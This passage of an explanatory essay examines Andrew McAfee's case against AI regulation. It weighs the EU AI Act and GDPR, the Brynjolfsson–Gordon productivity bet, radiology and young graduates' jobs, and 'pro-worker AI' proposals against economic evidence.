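They trace part of the shortage to pensions. Americans hold retirement savings worth 153% of GDP, much of it in plans that invest in shares, while most European countries pay pensions mainly out of current contributions. If they are right, repealing the AI Act would do little to reduce this shortage.

But they did not test whether technology regulation matters, and they say their estimate linking sales to the local economy is not causal. Investors may also avoid Europe partly because of its rules, as McAfee thinks they do with retail banking. So the paper makes a good case for other causes but does not rule out regulation.

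Draghi's report found that close to 30% of the unicorns (startups that reach a value of over $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. GDPR and the AI Act still apply to companies that move if they serve European customers, so these companies probably moved for funding and a bigger market, or perhaps for lighter taxes and labor laws.

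McAfee would agree with some of this. He told Lindsey that strict labor laws and unfavorable taxes also hold Europe back, and the bankruptcy and labor laws Bradford cites are government rules too. But McAfee wants the EU to stop adding rules for technology companies and remove existing ones, while Bradford wants it to finish the single market, which would take much new European law to replace 27 national versions. The AI Act can help unify the market, because a system that counts as high-risk in France also counts as high-risk in Poland. If the EU repealed it and national governments wrote their own AI laws, a startup could end up with more rules to follow.

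### Vestager's argument that rules help

Margrethe Vestager, who led the EU's digital policy when the Commission proposed the AI Act, argued that the law would make Europe more competitive. She expected customers to trust AI more if it had to meet clear standards. If other countries copied those standards, European companies would already be used to them.

McAfee argues in *European Competitiveness, and How Not to Fix It* that the AI Act will probably repeat what happened with GDPR. By 2026 he was blunter. He told Lindsey that he had heard senior EU officials call regulation Europe's superpower, he thought "with a straight face", and said that this superpower adds rules but never removes any.

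GDPR is a fair test of Vestager's idea, and the results favor McAfee. Europe did export its rules. Bradford notes that Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft adopted GDPR as their worldwide privacy standard because following one set of rules was easier than following several. But all four companies are American, and Europe did not gain a comparable company of its own. Trust could still matter more for AI than it did for privacy, since a hospital or a bank may hesitate to buy a system that nobody has checked. Vestager's argument would then depend on standards that buyers recognize, and most of the standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished in October 2026.

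## Growth and jobs: the economics behind the position

McAfee thinks delay is costly because he expects AI to make people much richer. He measures this by labor productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a newsletter post from early 2026, he explained that faster productivity growth sooner brings better health care, less pollution and more chances to learn and travel. Small differences in the growth rate add up. American productivity grew by about 1.1% a year in the 2010s, a rate that would double it in 63 years. At 1.8% a year, it would double in 39.

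### Fast machines and slow companies

McAfee and Brynjolfsson treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning that it spreads through most industries and changes how they work, as steam and electricity did. McAfee expects AI to improve faster than most people imagine, but he thinks big companies will adopt it more slowly than its enthusiasts expect.

To explain the speed, he and Brynjolfsson borrowed a story from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. An emperor agrees to pay an adviser one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The emperor can supply the roughly 4 billion grains he owes after 32 squares, but not the 18 quintillion he owes after 64. Computing power has also doubled steadily for decades, a pattern known as Moore's Law, and in 2014 the two men wrote that it seemed to be entering the second half of the board. McAfee told Lindsey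 that the prediction was "very loose, very poorly phrased" but had held up pretty well, because one should expect strange surprises, such as large language models, in the second half.

The story is a better argument for taking AI seriously than for waiting to regulate it. If steady progress looks unimpressive for years and then astonishing, some of the harms may arrive the same way, leaving legislators less time to react than they had with the smartphone.

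McAfee uses electricity as his example of slow adoption. A century ago, many factories ran on one big steam engine in the basement. When electricity became cheaper, their owners replaced the engine with one big electric motor and considered the job done. Then newcomers, whom he calls "weirdos", pointed out that small electric motors also work well, so every machine could have its own. Manufacturers argued about this in their trade journals for decades. By the end of the change, different companies were on top.

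The old companies whose executives McAfee teaches want everyone involved, fear expensive mistakes and plan at length before acting. He expects startups to move faster because they have no old routines to protect. He has underestimated startups himself. According to MIT Sloan's *An MIT expert on which companies will succeed in the AI era*, an investor told him about a decade ago that SpaceX might cover the world in cheap satellite internet. McAfee dismissed the idea because he thought the established space companies would already have done it if it were possible. SpaceX launched its 10,000th internet satellite in March 2026.

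This is why he worries about rules that burden new companies. But by his own account, management is the main thing slowing down old ones. A hospital chain that needs five years to reorganize around AI may lose little if its supplier spends three months on safety paperwork, but the loss is much greater if the paperwork prevents the supplier from being founded.

### The productivity bet

The Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon doubts that digital technology is as important as people like McAfee believe. He keeps asking why it does not show up in the productivity statistics, and McAfee agrees that this is the right place to look. American productivity growth did jump from 1995 to about 2004 but then fell back.

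McAfee thinks Brynjolfsson will win his bet with Gordon that productivity in the US private nonfarm business sector will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The stakes are $400, but Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He expected a slow start. With Daniel Rock and the economist Chad Syverson, he had described a "J-curve", in which companies first spend time and money reorganizing around a new technology, so measured productivity may dip before it rises. In early 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote that the US was moving from this investment phase to a "harvest phase".

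Brynjolfsson will probably win. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5, puts productivity growth at 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. He would lose only if growth averaged less than about 1% a year for the rest of the decade.

A win for Brynjolfsson would prove less than it seems to. Growth of 2.2% a year is exactly the American average since 1947. The benchmark looked ambitious because productivity grew so slowly in the 2010s, probably in part because of the lingering effects of the 2008 financial crisis. Gordon and Sayed (2024) estimate that productivity would have grown by 1.9% a year in that decade, instead of 1.1%, without the effects of the recession and the rehiring that followed. If they are right, Brynjolfsson could win with growth slightly below that 1.9%.

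The timing does not clearly point to AI either. Productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while companies were using more and more AI. These figures are volatile, so the slowdown may mean nothing. Rock told McAfee that the AI now affecting the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up. If so, we can learn little from the bet about the technology that governments are now trying to regulate.

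Some of the growth may also come from companies buying more software. Indeed Hiring Lab cites an official finding that software investment rose by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024. Total factor productivity is a stricter test because it subtracts the contribution of extra equipment and software. Syverson (2026) is more cautious than his J-curve co-authors. He finds the evidence of gains in particular businesses convincing, but writes that for the whole economy "we do not yet know for sure".

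### Tasks, jobs and radiologists

McAfee does not expect "massive, sustained technological unemployment", although some people who run AI companies predict mass unemployment among office workers within a year or two. He told Lindsey that a job is a bundle of tasks, so automating 40% of the tasks does not mean an employer can dismiss 40% of the people. The remaining tasks may become more valuable, and customers may buy more of the service as it gets cheaper.

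The effect on employment depends on how much more customers buy. If software takes over 40% of the hours in a job, each worker can serve about two-thirds more customers, so employment holds steady only if demand also rises by two-thirds. That can happen where high prices had kept many customers away, but it is unlikely for something like payroll processing, because a company needs to run its payroll only once per pay period, whatever the price.

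McAfee's favorite example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that medical schools should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Ten years have now passed, and McAfee says that Hinton was broadly right about the software, which reads images better than top doctors, but that America has more radiologists than it did in 2016. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025.

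The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, compares radiologists to the canary that miners took underground to detect gas. A dead canary may have died of something else, but a live one means the air is safe. Radiology looked like an easy job to automate, so its survival should make people more confident about other jobs.

Radiology is McAfee's best example of a job that survived AI, but regulation protects radiologists from competition that other workers face. They hold medical licenses, and a hospital needs somebody to answer for a missed tumor. McAfee told Lindsey that AI would change programming fastest because no "thicket of regulation" protects it, and he expects change to be slow in heavily regulated fields. The example is therefore weaker evidence about programmers, or about radiologists if regulation were relaxed.

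McAfee is "pretty confident" that AI will lead some industries to need fewer people, as happened in farming, dock work and manufacturing. American factories kept producing more as they employed fewer workers. He says it is an open question how many industries AI will affect this way, and he does not promise that every occupation will survive.

### Young graduates

The most worrying evidence about jobs comes from McAfee's co-author Erik Brynjolfsson. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

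The 19% is a relative figure, so it does not mean that one in five young workers in these occupations lost a job. Much of the gap could come from companies hiring fewer people or from faster growth in other occupations.

Economists disagree about the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young people in these fields are struggling but consider the AI explanation flawed. They were responding to a 2025 version of the study, which found a gap of 16%. According to a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The AI explanation fits that date poorly, because ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and few companies could have changed their hiring in response that year. American interest rates had been rising since March, and rising rates tend to hurt hiring at technology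 companies.

Interest rates don't easily explain the whole pattern, though. The gap was still widening in 2026, and a general slump in technology should have hurt experienced programmers too, unless companies cut back mainly by not hiring beginners. AI probably contributed, but it is unclear how much.

McAfee takes the finding seriously. He told Lindsey that demand was softening "right where you'd expect it", because companies have to teach new graduates a lot before they become productive. He said "Man, I have no idea" when asked, in effect, where this leads.

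His own explanation implies a problem that markets may be slow to correct. A company that trains a beginner pays the full cost, but a competitor can hire that person away two years later. If AI can do the beginner's work, each company has a reason to let others do the training. The resulting shortage of experienced people would appear only years later, and training more of them would take years more.

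### Whether governments should steer AI

McAfee told Lindsey he was "really reluctant" to have governments steer AI so that it displaces as few current workers as possible. Job losses are easier to predict than new jobs, so officials who protect the jobs that AI threatens may prevent better ones from being created. He expects new companies to keep needing people and does not believe that one-person firms will capture big markets, because entrepreneurship is "still a group sport".

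Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, disagree. In their book *Power and Progress*, they argue that who gains from a technology depends on who holds power. *Power and Progress (Book Review)* cites their example of farming improvements that paid for ever bigger cathedrals while the peasants suffered more than before. Such periods could last for generations, so people harmed by creative destruction may not live to benefit from what it creates.

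They also think people can choose what kind of AI to build. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* describes a 2026 paper they wrote with their colleague David Autor. The paper sorts technologies into five types by their effect on workers and finds that only one, technologies that create new tasks, is unambiguously good for workers. AI could, for example, help a data center technician spot early signs of danger and take on harder work, but many companies use it mainly to do existing work with fewer people.

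The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) also uses radiology as an example, describing software that gives the doctor its own assessment of a scan. When the two disagree, she can only accept its answer or keep hers. A system built to discuss the case with her might lead to a third diagnosis. On this view, the fact that radiologists still have jobs does not show that companies are building the most useful tools for them.

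McAfee's best reply is that nobody can reliably tell which AI systems are "pro-worker" before people use them. His colleagues who don't know Python now use Claude to write a thousand lines of it in a day, so for them the tool creates new tasks. A junior programmer may lose a job because of the same tool. An official who had to approve only "pro-worker" AI would need the foresight that McAfee thinks officials lack. Governments could instead let companies build what they like and use taxes and benefits to share the gains.

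That reply is a good argument against licensing AI by its expected effect on jobs, but a weaker one against changing employers' incentives. American employers pay payroll tax on wages and none on software, which already favors automation. Removing that advantage would not require anyone to predict which products will succeed. McAfee supports a carbon price, which also changes incentives without requiring such predictions, so he could accept this change without giving up permissionless innovation.

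Sharing the gains afterwards also depends on politics. If AI makes a few companies very powerful, they may resist the taxes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American workers received 53.0% of business output as pay in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, productivity rose by 2.1% and hourly pay after inflation by 1.0%. AI may have had little to do with this gap, but the gap shows that productivity growth does not reach workers automatically. McAfee agrees that distribution matters and writes in a footnote to his post that everyone should have "a fair shot to share in that bounty".

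### Large gains and lost gains

McAfee claims that AI will bring large gains in economic growth and that regulation would forfeit them. If Brynjolfsson wins his bet, that would support only the first claim.

The economic cost of a rule is the part of AI's gains that people lose because of it. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI adds 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, so that people end up producing about 7% more per hour. A rule that delays these gains by six months leaves output about 0.35% lower until it catches up. That is a real loss, and in medicine the delay could lead to deaths, but the lost output is a twentieth of the total gain. A rule that permanently kept out the companies responsible for half the gain would lower output by ten times as much.

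A given rule may even do less harm when the potential gains are large. Compliance costs of $1 million will make a startup abandon a product worth $500,000, but not one worth $100 million. McAfee can answer that founders do not know in advance what their product will be worth, and that investors may refuse to pay the $1 million before anyone finds out.

He has some evidence for the second claim. Lindsey pointed out in their conversation that the internet raised productivity growth for about ten years in the United States and nowhere else, though other rich countries had the same technology. McAfee would attribute the difference to regulation, as he does Europe's shortage of large young companies, but management, market size and the supply of capital could also explain it.

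Better evidence would come from comparing how many companies enter a market with and without a rule. The study of Android apps did this for GDPR and found a large drop in entry. Nobody can make that comparison for the AI Act's main high-risk duties until they take effect.
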